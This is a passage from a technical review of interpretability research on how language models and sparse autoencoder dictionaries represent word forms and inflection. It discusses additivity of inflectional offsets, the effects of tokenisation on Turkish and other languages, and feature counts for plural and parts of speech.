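Accuracy for lexemes and accuracy for inflection are also hard to compare, because a lexeme probe chooses among thousands of labels and an inflection probe among nine at most. A probe that always predicted "singular" would be correct for about 44% of the Turkish test words. Li and Subramani acknowledge that this difference in difficulty could explain part of the gap.

The inflection labels are also ones that English has, such as plural, past and third person. None marks case or possessor, even for Turkish and Russian, so *ev* ("house"), *evde* ("in the house") and *evim* ("my house") all count as singular. Only 33 of about 1,440 Turkish test words were plural. The study therefore shows that a few Turkish inflectional values are readable, but it did not test case and possessor, which make the paradigm large.

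In experiments on English, Li and Subramani found that lexeme accuracy fell and lexeme selectivity rose as OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B trained. We would expect this if the models gradually discarded the identity of each form and kept more of what the forms share. They also compared attention outputs, which bring in information from other tokens, with the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds. In middle layers, lexeme accuracy was roughly 0.2 to 0.4 on attention outputs and 0.6 to 0.9 on the residual stream, so a dictionary trained on attention outputs would have less lexeme information to learn from.

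### Does moving along the inflection direction change the word?

Li and Subramani also tried to change a word's inflection by editing its activations. For a target value *i*, such as past tense, they computed

$$\mathbf{s}_i = \mu_i - \lambda\,\bar{\mu}_{\text{others}}$$

where μ<sub>*i*</sub> is the mean activation on words with that value, the second mean is the average over all other values, and λ ranges from 1 to 100. They added this vector to the activations on 1,000 test words and asked the linear probe to classify the results. In most models, the probe changed its answer in 98% to 100% of cases. DeBERTa V3 Large was an exception, with a sudden drop about three quarters of the way through.

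This evidence is weaker than it looks from the figures. A linear probe's score for a label is a weighted sum, so adding a fixed vector changes that score by the same amount for every word. A large enough vector in the right direction will flip every answer, regardless of what the model itself would do. Li and Subramani say they measured changes in the probe's answers, not in the text the model produces. The experiment confirms that the probe separates the values along a few directions, but doesn't show that the model would write *houses* instead of *house*.

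Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, compared their results with the model's own predictions. They gave GPT-J prompts in which the next word should be a particular form of a given word, such as its plural. They then tried to predict the model's final state **o**, from which it picks the next token, using only the activation **s** on the given word in a layer between the third and the ninth:

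$$\mathbf{o} \approx \beta W\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{b}$$

The matrix *W* is the average, over example words, of the model's derivatives, which measure how small changes in **s** affect **o**. The vector **b** is a constant for the relation, and β corrects the scale. Xia and Kalita call this version affine and the version with *W***s** alone linear. They counted a prediction as faithful if its top token matched the model's, and tested only the words for which the model produced the right form, which were nearly all of the words.

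On 14 English relations of inflection and derivation, the linear version was faithful 90% of the time and the affine version 95%. On other relations, such as general knowledge, the figures were 40% and 61%. The study also tested Llama-7b in eight languages, including Turkish, but on only one grammatical relation, the plural. Across German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, the linear version was faithful 56% of the time and the affine version 68%.

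Xia and Kalita also tried two fixed offsets, adding **b** to **s** without the matrix and adding the average difference between **o** and **s**. Both did much worse and failed to reproduce the inflected forms. If this applied to *house* and *houses* within a layer, the change from singular to plural would depend on the noun. There would then be no shared plural direction **p**, and a dictionary with one plural feature could not describe the change.

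But besides making the noun plural, the offset had to turn an early representation of the word into a prediction about the next token, many layers later. The early and late states can encode the same lexeme along different directions, and then no fixed vector will turn one into the other for every word. The success of *W* without **b** also doesn't show that plural has no direction of its own, since Xia and Kalita computed *W* on prompts that already called for the plural.

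There is some evidence that models do use fixed offsets when computing a prediction. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) prompted models of 124 million to 176 billion parameters with examples of a task to continue. For several tasks, including putting verbs into the past tense, a key step was a simple addition, usually by a feedforward (MLP) layer. Xia and Kalita based one of their failed offsets on this work, but the addition that Merullo and colleagues describe is one step in the computation and does not have to replace all the layers in between.

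### Building word forms by addition

The clearest support for addition comes from a model's input and output tables of vectors. The model looks up the first vector for each token in the input table and scores possible next tokens against the output table. In *Vocab Diet*, Reif, Kaplan and Schwartz (2026) propose storing one vector for *walk* and building *walked* by adding a vector for past tense. The experiments described here are from an earlier version of the paper (2025).

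They used a database of inflected forms to find pairs such as *walk* and *walked* in which both words are single tokens. The offset for a form type *t* is the average difference between the two vectors,

$$\mathbf{o}_t = \frac{1}{|R(t)|}\sum_{w \in R(t)} \left(\mathbf{e}_w - \mathbf{e}_{b(w)}\right)$$

where *R*(*t*) is the set of words of that type and *b*(*w*) is the base form of *w*. To test an offset, they added it to a base word's vector and put the sum into a prompt that repeats one placeholder four times. The sum passed if the model went on to write the intended form.

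This worked well for English words with their own token. With Llama-3-8B, 92% of noun plurals and 71% of past tenses passed. Words split into several tokens were a harder test, because they had not been used to compute the offset and the model had never received them as one vector. Of these, 30% of plurals and 9% of past tenses passed. When Reif and colleagues also looked for the intended word in the model's first ten layers, the figures rose to 56% and 29%, so the early layers seem to complete or correct some of the sums. Derived words such as *walkable* mostly failed.

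Few words in other languages are single tokens in Llama's vocabulary, so the study used ALLaM-7B for Arabic and EuroLLM-9B for German, Russian and Spanish.

| Language | Nouns with own token | Nouns without | Verbs with own token | Verbs without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89% | 35% | 76% | 16% |
| Spanish | 76% | 46% | 67% | 35% |
| German | – | – | 82% | 36% |
| Russian | 63% | 21% | 83% (6 words) | 30% (10 words) |
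| Arabic | 77% | 14% | 41% | 14% |

Offsets therefore work outside English, and they work better for unseen Spanish verbs than for unseen English ones, though the models differ as well as the languages. But the study treats each combination of grammatical values as one form type. Russian *domam*, "to the houses", would be *dom* plus a single offset for "dative plural", with no separate vectors for dative and plural. The study therefore tests the compromise from the last section, one feature per noun and one per combination of endings. It doesn't show that dative and plural have separate vectors that add together.

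Reif and colleagues then replaced about 10,000 of Llama-3-8B's tokens with sums, in both input and output. They trained only the offsets, and kept the original tokens wherever the model had failed to recognise a sum. The average score on nine benchmarks fell from 62.9 to 62.1, though the score on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, fell from 66.5 to 58.2. The published version frees 10% to 40% of the vocabulary; it trains small added modules and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. A model that still works after such a replacement must be able to use the sums, even if they only approximate the vectors it learned.

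These findings are compatible with Xia and Kalita's. Reif and colleagues add an offset to one entry of a table to reach another entry in the same table, whereas Xia and Kalita's offset had to map a middle layer to the final state. Inflection could be additive at both ends of a model even if mapping one end to the other requires a matrix.

Additivity also varies between models. Reif and colleagues compared 13 and found that offsets generally worked better in models with 8,000 to 10,000 English words in their vocabulary, such as Llama 2, than in those with about 40,000, such as Gemma 2 9B. They conclude that models with large vocabularies tend to learn each form separately. Offsets might therefore work better in richly inflected languages, where most forms have no token of their own. However, the models also differ in many ways besides vocabulary size.

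### Addition within a layer

Researchers often train SAEs on middle layers, so the most relevant question is whether two forms of a word differ by a fixed vector within one such layer. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tested this in Llama-2-7b. They took the activations on four words, such as *coding*, *code*, *dance* and *dancing*, and checked whether

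$$\text{coding} - \text{code} + \text{dance} \approx \text{dancing}$$

The test succeeded if *dancing* was the nearest of all the words in the task, which is easier than being the nearest word in the whole vocabulary.

On the raw activations, such sums beat chance but often failed. Feucht and colleagues suspected that unrelated information was interfering, and used attention heads, the separate units that make up attention, to filter it out. Some heads copy the meaning of earlier words and others copy the exact tokens. For each kind, they combined the weights of 80 heads into a matrix that extracts what those heads normally copy:

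$$L = \sum_{\text{heads}} O\,V$$

Here *V* and *O* are the two matrices that determine what a head copies. On activations transformed by the meaning matrix, arithmetic such as *Athens* − *Greece* + *China* = *Beijing* gave the right word 80% of the time, against 47% on raw activations. The token matrix worked better for changes of spelling, such as *code* to *coding*. Keeping only 256 of the 4,096 dimensions of either matrix largely preserved accuracy, so the relevant information occupies a small part of the activation.

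Noun plurals worked with both matrices, while verb forms such as *searches* worked only with the token matrix. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the verb ending has more to do with agreement than with meaning. This also complicates the search for a single plural feature, because a model may represent "more than one" separately from "ends in -s". If it does, a dictionary should have a feature for each, and it would be a mistake to count them as one split concept.

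Without this filtering, an SAE has to reconstruct the whole activation, including whatever interferes with the sums. The grammatical tasks were also entirely in English, where an ending usually adds one grammatical value, so the result isn't direct evidence about a Turkish noun with separate endings for number, possessor and case.

### What the sum leaves out

*Everyone Was Right* (2026) directly measures departures from additivity in six models. It divides the variation in a word's activation into a part due to the word, a part due to its grammatical class, and an interaction, which is whatever the sum of the first two doesn't account for. If *houses* were exactly **h** + **p**, the interaction would be zero.

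The study applies this to part of speech and grammatical role (such as subject or object), not to inflection. For part of speech, the word accounted for 66% to 85% of the variation, the class for 4% to 8% and the interaction for 10% to 25%. For grammatical role, the interaction was smaller, at 5% to 9%, and about as large as the effect of the role itself. Role is probably the better guide to inflection, because a noun and a verb with the same spelling often differ in meaning, while *house* and *houses* hardly do. Even so, with an interaction that large, a shared feature for "object" would capture only about half of what changes when a noun becomes an object.

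Older work on word vectors points to similar remainders in inflection. It used simpler methods that give each word form one fixed vector, learned from the texts in which it occurs. *Making sense of spoken plurals* (2022) reports that the offset between singular and plural vectors in English differs systematically between classes of meaning, and that using a separate offset for each class predicts plurals better than using one for all nouns. Several plural features for different kinds of noun could therefore reflect real differences in use.

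Case complicates the question further. *Modeling morphology with Linear Discriminative Learning* (2021) builds vectors for German forms by adding separate vectors for lexeme, number and case. It contrasts these sums with the vectors of real forms, whose quirks make an unseen form very hard to interpret. *Analyzing Finnish Inflectional Classes through Discriminative Lexicon and Deep Learning Models* (2025) covers 2,000 common nouns with 104,716 distinct forms. It cites earlier work in which case was easy to predict from the vectors but the meaning of plural varied by case. Its own analysis found that case, number and inflectional class (the group of nouns that take the same endings) interact. If the same is true inside a language model, even perfect features for Finnish case and number would leave part of each form unexplained.

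The additive assumption is therefore a fair approximation for frequent words and single inflectional changes, especially in English. For Spanish, German, Russian and Arabic, there is evidence for it in the input and output embedding tables, where a single offset represents a whole combination of inflectional values. For Turkish and Hungarian, the evidence from language models covers little more than number and a few verb forms, and the Finnish evidence comes only from word vectors. None of these studies tests whether number, possessor and case have separate directions in a model's middle layers, and none covers Korean, Tamil or Swahili.

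A remainder would change the earlier calculation. Suppose that *houses* is really **h** + **p** + **e**, where **e** belongs to that form alone. A dictionary then needs an entry for **e** whether or not absorption occurs, as it did for the specific concept in Chanin and colleagues' toy experiment, so absorption needs no extra width. The larger the remainder, the more likely common forms are to get their own features.

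## What changes when a word is cut into several tokens?

An SAE receives one activation vector per token and has no information about which tokens belong to the same word. The calculation for *evlerimde* ("in my houses") assumed a single vector for the whole word. If the tokeniser cuts the word into three pieces, the dictionary has to reconstruct three different vectors. The features it learns then depend partly on where the cuts fall and on how far the model has combined the pieces into a representation of the whole word.

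### Where the cuts fall

In *Morpheus*, Şakar (2026) trained several tokenisers on Turkish text. Two use byte pair encoding (BPE), one starting from characters and the other from the bytes that encode them.

| English | Turkish | Morphemes | BPE | Byte-level BPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| my dog | *köpeğim* | köpeğ + im | köp + eğim | köp + eğim |
| at the hours | *saatlerde* | saat + ler + de | saatlerde | saat + lerde |
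| of the flower | *çiçeğin* | çiçeğ + in | çiç + eğin | çiç + eğin |

English tokenisers usually divide text at spaces first and keep common words whole, so "my dog" becomes *my* and *dog*. In Turkish, "my dog" is the single word *köpeğim*, which both Turkish tokenisers split into *köp* and *eğim*, two letters before the noun ends. The piece *eğim* therefore contains the end of the noun as well as *-im* ("my"), and *köp* could also be the start of *köprü* ("bridge"). BPE leaves *saatlerde* whole, while byte-level BPE splits it into the noun *saat* and *lerde*, which combines the plural and case endings.

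Even if words were cut exactly between stem and ending, the same stem or ending could have more than one spelling. The Turkish for "dog" is *köpek*, and its final *k* softens to *ğ* before a vowel, so the noun would still have two spellings and two tokens. The plural ending is *-ler* or *-lar*, depending on the vowel before it. A dictionary can share features across these spellings only if the model has learned that they are equivalent.

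Şakar also compared the tokenisers' cuts with the morpheme boundaries in about 30,000 inflected words. F1 combines the share of true boundaries that a tokeniser finds with the share of its cuts that fall on true boundaries, and a perfect score is 1. BPE scored 0.35, byte-level BPE 0.44, and Şakar's own tokeniser, which learns to predict morpheme boundaries, 0.61.

These tokenisers use their whole vocabulary for Turkish, while those of most large models divide theirs among many languages. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenisers, shows how some of them split *sayısı* ("its number", from *sayı* and *-sı*). Llama 3.2's tokeniser keeps the word as one token. GPT-4o's splits it into *say* + *ısı*, cutting one letter too early, and GPT-2's splits it into four tokens, *say* + *ı* + *s* + *ı*.

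Tokenizers also split English words, sometimes between morphemes. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Llama 2, whose tokenizer splits *directing* into *direct* and *ing*.

### How the pieces become a word

In most current language models, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions, so the whole word first becomes available at its last token.

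Kaplan and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B assembles a split word at its last token. They took 10,000 English words and made nonwords by shuffling tokens between them, keeping beginnings at the beginning and endings at the end. A nearest-neighbour classifier using the model's representation of the last token could tell words from nonwords, with accuracy peaking at 89% in layer 13. Accuracy reached only 61% on the second-to-last token, so the model was not just responding to tokens that often occur together.

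Kaplan and colleagues tested which word the last token of a split word represented by inserting its activation into a prompt that asked the model to repeat a word. With activations from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the full word in 64% of cases, although it had never received such a vector as input. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's activation produced the full word. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that these words may be missing from the model's "inner lexicon". If so, rare forms of a Turkish noun might well be missing too, but the experiment covered only English.

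Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced the process to particular parts of the model. They took 8,933 English words that are single tokens in Llama 2 7B and ran each one whole and artificially split, as in *ta* + *ble*. They measured success by canonicity, the cosine similarity between the activations on the last piece and on the whole word in the second-to-last layer. In the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, the model's top guess for the next token matched its guess after the whole word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth.

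They then paired a split that worked with one that failed. In some pairs the last piece was the same, as in *po* + *or* (which worked) and *err* + *or* (which failed), so only information from the earlier piece could explain the difference. They copied one component's output at the last piece from the successful run into the failed one and measured how far this moved the result towards *poor*. Copying the attention output in Layer 1, the second layer, closed 53% of the gap. The same operation had about an eighth of that effect in ordinary two-word sequences such as *the cat* and *a cat*.

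Other pairs shared the first piece, as in *fo* + *lder* and *fo* + *od*. For these pairs, copying the attention output closed 1% of the gap, while copying the output of the MLP in the same layer closed 53%. Attention thus brings in a signal from the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the piece already there. In words with more pieces, the middle ones pass the signal along. The last piece first contained enough to close 80% of the gap at Layer 2 in two-piece words and at Layer 6 in six-piece words.

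All twelve models in the study divided the work in this way, but at different speeds. Those with rotary position encoding, which represents the distance between tokens, took 1 to 5 layers to assemble words split into two pieces. Those that learn a separate vector for each position took 5 to 10. GPT-2 Large took until Layer 15 of 36 to assemble words split into four pieces. A dictionary trained on early layers of such a model would contain many half-assembled words, and more of them in a language whose words are split into more pieces.

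Cutting a word at a morpheme boundary doesn't guarantee that the model will recognise it. *Sh* + *own* had a canonicity of 0.96, while *show* + *n* had only 0.29. After *show* + *n*, the model's top guess was *ights*, as if the *n* had begun the word *nights*. *Ad* + *vanced* also worked better than *advance* + *d*. Busigin and Pinter chose such examples for their large differences, and the model's own tokeniser would never produce these splits. A model gets far more training on a Turkish suffix that regularly has its own token. Still, the examples show that a model can fail to recognise an ending even when it is a separate token.

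The design needs a whole-word token for comparison, so it excludes words that the tokeniser always divides, which include most forms in a large paradigm. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) provide a little evidence on one language with large paradigms, Arabic, in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. They trained small models on five languages and examined them with cross-layer transcoders, dictionaries whose features predict the outputs of MLP layers. They trained the tokeniser on equal amounts of text in each language, but it still often cut Arabic words into small fragments. In the examples they traced, the layers up to layer 3 of 12 mostly reassembled those words.

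### Features for endings and features for forms

Suppose a tokeniser cuts *saatlerde* into *saat* + *lerde*. At the input, the second position holds only the token *lerde*, and a feature for it could fire on every noun with that ending. This is the compromise dictionary from the earlier calculation, with one feature per noun and one per combination of endings. A few layers later, the same position represents the whole word, so there is again an incentive to merge the noun and its ending into one feature.

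If *saatlerde* is a single token, its ending has no position of its own. The model starts from a vector used only for that form, so a form-specific feature is easy to learn. If a word is instead cut in the wrong place, leaving *eğim* as a token, a feature for that token could apply to *köpeğim* ("my dog") and *çiçeğim* ("my flower") but not to *evim* ("my house"). The feature would look like a narrow fragment of "my" even if the model had a general direction for the possessor.

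Cutting a word into several tokens also gives it more active features. A TopK dictionary with 50 active features per token has 150 for a word in three pieces. The extra features help less than they seem to, because the last piece has to represent the whole word with its own 50.

In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) estimate that 35% to 45% of the features in a set of SAEs for GPT-2 Small mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs of tokens (the groups overlap). Their explanation is that short sequences recur far more often in the training data than any particular wider context, so the SAE lowers its loss most by memorising them. In a comparison of dictionary sizes, features in larger dictionaries responded strongly to fewer different tokens.

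Form-specific features can come from tokenization as well as from grammar. If *house* and *houses* are both frequent tokens, each may get its own feature because it is frequent, like any other common token. BPE gives tokens to frequent strings, so the forms with their own token are mostly those for which sparsity would favour a separate feature anyway. In a dictionary learned from Turkish text, many token features would probably represent word fragments, and features for pairs of tokens would play the role that single-token features play in English.

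Dooms and Wilhelm's remedy is to store one vector **v**<sub>*t*</sub> for every token *t* and add it to the reconstruction:

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec} + \mathbf{v}_t$$

The dictionary then has to account only for what the token alone does not predict. In GPT-2 Small, the method gave equally good reconstructions with codes about 25% sparser, and fewer than 5% of the features responded strongly to single tokens. It also improved SAEs for Pythia 1.4B, though those were trained only briefly.

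For inflection, a lookup table with one vector per token would mostly move the problem from the dictionary to the table. The stored vector for *houses* could contain both the stem vector **h** and the plural vector **p**, so learning either as a feature would help the dictionary little. A Turkish form split into several tokens would benefit less, because the table has no entry for the whole form. Dooms and Wilhelm propose extending the table to longer sequences, but covering all common Turkish forms would take as many entries as a dictionary with one feature per form has features.

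### Which piece to read

In a left-to-right model, the activation on *köp* can contain the "my" of *köpeğim* only as a guess from the preceding context. A study that reads first pieces might find the same feature on several forms of "dog" and conclude that the dictionary has a shared lexeme feature, while one that reads last pieces might find a different feature on each form, and both could be right about the same dictionary. The part-of-speech study in the next section reads the first piece and Li and Subramani read the last, so their results are not directly comparable for words in several pieces.

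Models such as BERT process text in both directions, so the vector for a word's first piece can reflect the word's ending. Some studies of these models average the vectors of all the pieces instead. Şakar did this for the Turkish model BERTurk, giving it one word at a time. A linear probe identified case with an accuracy of 0.89, compared with 0.20 for always guessing the most common case. Turkish case, which Li and Subramani's labels left out, is therefore linearly readable in at least one model. But the vectors did not place the forms of a lexeme close together. When Şakar used them to retrieve other forms of a word, BERTurk scored 0.38 out of 1, while a multilingual retrieval model scored 0.72.

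In *What Do Tokenizer Comparisons Measure?*, Antall and Saha (2026) show that a comparison of tokenisers can depend on whether the first piece of each word is read or all its pieces are averaged. They trained small models to find names and dates in Amharic news, using BPE and several tokenisers that give each word's root its own token. With the first piece, all the root-based tokenisers scored slightly but not significantly below BPE. With the average, they scored 7 to 9 F1 points above it (on a scale of 100). In two large pretrained models, the choice changed the score by less than one point. Those models read in both directions, so this result does not justify using the first piece in a left-to-right model.

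### Do morpheme boundaries deserve the credit?

A root-based tokeniser uses linguistic roots and also cuts words more finely than BPE. To separate the two effects, Antall and Saha built a control with the same cuts and vocabulary size but random roots. In Amharic, *säbbärä* ("he broke") and *säbari* ("breaker") share the root *s-b-r*, so the real tokeniser gives them the same root token. The control assigns each word a random root. Any advantage of real roots over random ones must then come from grouping related words.

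They ran the experiment twice, with different code and different methods of finding roots. The table gives differences in F1 points, with the pieces averaged.

| Comparison | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Real roots against BPE | +9.11 | +1.25 |
| Random roots against BPE | +4.25 | −3.39 |
| Real roots against random roots | +4.86 | +4.65 |

Grouping helped by almost the same amount in both runs, but the different cutting helped in the first and hurt in the second. Comparing only real roots with BPE would have made the contribution of linguistics look nearly twice as large as it was in the first run and shown no clear benefit in the second. When Antall and Saha made ordinary BPE cut words more finely, scores rose by up to 7.7 points in Amharic and fell by up to 10.7 in Hausa, a related language with a different script.

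Their result is good evidence that small models benefit from a shared unit for related words, but weaker evidence about lexemes, because a root also joins words related by derivation, such as "broke" and "breaker". The models had at most about two million parameters and learned from 1,750 sentences, so each form was rare. A large model may learn to group related words without help from its tokeniser.

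Vemula, Sharma and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Rethinking Tokenization for Rich Morphology*, also found that other choices can matter more than morphology. They trained 72 small models on Telugu, Hindi and English. In Telugu, models whose tokenisers matched morpheme boundaries better tended to score higher across tasks, with a moderate rank correlation of 0.47. Replacing BPE with Unigram, which chooses the most probable division of a word, made a much larger difference. With the largest vocabulary, average scores were 65.8 for BPE and 77.3 for Unigram. Dividing words with an automatic morpheme finder before tokenising raised the BPE score by 1.5 points and lowered the Unigram score by 1.7. After they accounted for the tokenisation method, alignment still predicted performance on tasks such as part-of-speech tagging and parsing, but not on the other tasks.

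Alignment scores also depend on what counts as a boundary. The reference division of the Telugu word *ādhārapaḍatāmu* ("we depend") is *ādhārapaḍa* + *tā* + *mu*. BPE splits it into *ādhāra* + *paḍa* + *tāmu*, and the cut after *ādhāra* counts as an error. But *ādhāra* means "support" and *paḍa* comes from a verb meaning "fall", so the cut separates two meaningful parts. A dictionary with features for those parts would not obviously be worse than one with a single feature for "depend".

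Models that learn where to cut words do not always settle on morphemes. Vemula and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *What Tokens are Learned when Tokenization is Optimized Jointly with Language Modeling?*, trained small models to divide words and predict text at the same time. The English model moved from *rea* + *ping* to *reap* + *ing* and kept that division. The Tamil model produced the correct *vaku* + *ttu* early in training but later switched to *va* + *kutt* + *u*.

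The broadest comparison so far, *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (Lopardo, Salim and colleagues, 2026), covers 159 models and nine languages, including Turkish. None of the tokeniser measures, which included morphological alignment, reliably predicted performance across languages, tasks and sets of models.

All these results concern task scores. Two equally capable models could still have quite different dictionaries because one model's tokeniser has a single token for *saatlerde* and the other's splits it into *saat* + *lerde*. Finding more form-specific features in Turkish than in English would therefore be weak evidence about morphology unless the comparison matched words by their number of tokens and by how often those tokens occur.

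## Do existing dictionaries split concepts by word form?

As of December 2026, nobody has published a count of form-specific features across languages of different morphological richness. The available evidence comes from studies that examined trained dictionaries for other reasons, nearly all in English. They found shared features for plural and past tense, groups of features for parts of speech, and a few features that seem to fire on one form of a word but not others.

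### Shared features for plural

A dictionary with one feature per word form would have separate features for *dogs*, *songs* and *lamps*, and none for plural. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, found shared plural features in three models. They studied how the models choose between verb forms like *is* and *are* after openings such as "The man that the dog sees" and "The men that the dog sees". They trained SAEs on each model's input table and changed the noun's features one at a time.

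Their measure *B* is the model's preference for singular verb forms, combined over 367 verb pairs. They set a feature on the plural noun to the value it has on the singular noun, and computed

$$\text{strength} = \frac{B(\text{plural sentence, feature changed}) - B(\text{plural sentence})}{B(\text{singular sentence}) - B(\text{plural sentence})}$$

A strength of 1 means that changing this one feature makes the model choose verbs after *men* as it would after *man*. A second figure gives the strength for the reverse change, from singular to plural. The table covers sentences like the two above and features with a strength over 0.2.

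| Model | Plural features | Strongest feature, plural to singular | Same feature, singular to plural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 8 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 3 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 2 | 0.46 | 0.69 |

In Gemma and Llama, one plural feature had the largest effect in all three types of sentence tested. Pythia's plural features differ by the meaning of the noun. One responds most to people (*men*, *children*, *hunters*), another to objects (*balloons*, *lamps*, *trucks*) and a third to art, learning and faith (*songs*, *poets*, *churches*). This resembles the older finding that the offset between singular and plural word vectors depends on the class of noun. The division is imperfect, though, because several features must fire on the same noun or their directions must overlap. The eight strengths add up to 3.6, but the total would be at most about 1 if each noun had a single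 plural feature.

These results show that a dictionary can represent plural across many nouns, but they do not rule out features for single forms, for three reasons. Solinsky and Pakhomov averaged each feature's effect over many sentences, so a feature that fired only on *songs* would have had too small an average effect to pass their threshold. They also used nested (Matryoshka) dictionaries, which are designed to preserve general features. Finally, the dictionaries for Gemma and Llama had 16,384 and 32,768 features, far fewer than the number of tokens in either model's vocabulary, so most word forms could not have had their own feature.

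The study found almost no features for singular. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the models treat singular as the default and mark only the plural. If so, the earlier calculation slightly overstates the savings in English. It gave *house* two directions, one for the lexeme and one for singular. If singular is the default, the activation is just **h**, and there is nothing to merge. Turkish *ev* would also be just **h**, since it has no ending for number, possessor or case. *Evlerimde* would still need four directions.

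### How many features does a part of speech need?

Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, measured how many features it takes to cover a grammatical category. They used Llama-3-8B and a dictionary of 131,072 features for layer 30, close to the model's output. They recorded which features fired on the first piece of each word in GUM, an English treebank (a corpus with grammatical labels on every word) of about 252,000 tokens.

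For each of 17 parts of speech, they trained a linear probe to recognise it from the feature strengths. They then ranked the features by how much weight the probe gave them as evidence for that category. The coverage of the top *k* features for category *c* is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_c(k) = \frac{1}{|T_c|}\sum_{t \in T_c} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{at least one of the top } k \text{ features fires on } t\big]$$

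where *T*<sub>*c*</sub> is the set of tokens in the category, and the bracket counts as 1 when the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. The size of a category's group is the smallest *k* that gives a coverage of at least 0.95.

Most open classes, which readily gain new words, needed large groups of features. Adjectives needed 81, adverbs 72, proper nouns 60, verbs 52 and common nouns 34 (several of these figures are calculated here from percentages in the paper). Among the closed classes, determiners needed 11, particles 8 and coordinating conjunctions such as *and* 4.

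A classifier using only the 498 different features in the 17 groups identified the correct part of speech for 88% of tokens, with a macro-F1 (the average F1 over all categories) of 0.78. Accuracy fell to 69% when Bondielli and colleagues replaced half of the features with randomly chosen ones, and to 24% when they replaced all of them. Using the raw activations instead gave slightly better results (92% and 0.84), so the dictionary's advantage is in showing where the information is.

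The groups overlap a great deal in what they fire on. To measure this, the study defines the distinctiveness of a category as

$$D(c) = \frac{M_{c,c}}{\sum_{c'} M_{c,c'}}$$

where *M*<sub>*c,c′*</sub> is the share of tokens in category *c* on which at least one feature from the group for *c′* fires. A score of 1 would mean that only the category's own group fires on its tokens, and chance is about 0.06. The mean was 0.27. Nouns scored 0.34, which means that features from nearly three groups fire on a typical noun, counting its own.

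To check for memorisation, Bondielli and colleagues repeated the probing with random labels, as Li and Subramani did. Accuracy was 54% and macro-F1 was 0.42, compared with 88% and 0.78 with the real labels. (The paper's text gives the second macro-F1 as 0.97, but its table gives 0.78, which also fits the gap it reports.) The features therefore carry a fair amount of information about particular word forms, and considerably more about what the words in a category share.

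### Does group size reflect word forms?

Bondielli and colleagues warn that a small group of features does not necessarily indicate an abstract category. A class with only a few unchanging words, such as determiners, needs no general feature, because one feature for *the*, another for *a* and so on would cover nearly all of it. They therefore interpret the differences in group size "primarily as a gradient in lexical variability", with more features needed for categories whose words vary more. They also found some sensitivity to form within a lexeme. In test sentences with *I have* or *I had*, the share of the auxiliary group that fired had two separate peaks, one for each form.

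This explanation is convincing for determiners and conjunctions, but it cannot fully account for nouns. The corpus has far more than 34 different nouns, so features that fire on many nouns must cover most noun tokens. The number of features each open class needed also does not follow how much the class inflects, since adverbs, which hardly inflect in English, needed more features than verbs.

The study's own comparison of layers creates a further difficulty:

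| Part of speech | Layer 2 | Layer 15 | Layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common nouns | 12 | 38 | 34 |
| Proper nouns | 22 | 47 | 60 |
| Prepositions | 71 | 35 | 16 |
| Subordinating conjunctions | 7 | 51 | 17 |

In layer 2, English prepositions needed six times as many features as common nouns, although there are far fewer prepositions and they never change form. The text is the same at every layer, so the variety of word forms cannot explain why this order reverses between layers. The model's processing, or the separate dictionaries trained on each layer, must also affect how many features each part of speech needs.

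English is also a poor language for testing the role of inflection. "Variety of word forms" combines the number of lexemes in a category with the number of forms each lexeme has. Morphological richness concerns only the number of forms per lexeme, which is small for every English category. A useful test would compare, say, equal numbers of English and Turkish nouns. If variety of form increases the size of a group, the Turkish group should be larger. Bondielli and colleagues call for work on more diverse languages.

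The English half of that comparison would be fairly easy to make, because they have released the feature activations for every token of GUM, a treebank that records lemma and number. They also built a set of simple sentences, such as "There is a dog", with 160 nouns in both singular and plural. The paper reports the results by part of speech, so it does not give the number of features that fire on *dogs* but not *dog*.

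### Features for past tense and other endings

*LinguaLens* (Jing, Yao and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest search for grammatical features, covering 145 linguistic phenomena, 99 in English and 46 in Chinese, in dictionaries for all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. For each phenomenon, the researchers wrote 50 pairs of sentences, each with one sentence that has the phenomenon and a version edited to remove it.

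They scored features on these pairs in two ways. Sufficiency is the probability that a feature is on in the original sentence, given that it is off in the edited one. Necessity is the probability that a feature is off in the edited sentence, given that it is on in the original. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. GPT-4o then examined the ten best features for each phenomenon and kept those that seemed to represent it. Three linguists reviewed 290 of its decisions and agreed with 96% of them.

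Morphology scored lowest in both languages:

| Domain | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Morphology | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Syntax | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Semantics | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Pragmatics | 0.79 | 0.70 |

These averages are a poor measure of inflection. About half of the English morphological phenomena are derivational, such as prefixes that negate a word and suffixes that turn an adjective into a verb. Chinese has almost no inflection, so its examples include suffixes comparable to *-ness* and *-ize*. Some of the edits also introduce errors. One pair changes "He was able to stabilize the situation" to "He was able to stable the situation", so a feature could distinguish the sentences by responding to the mistake.

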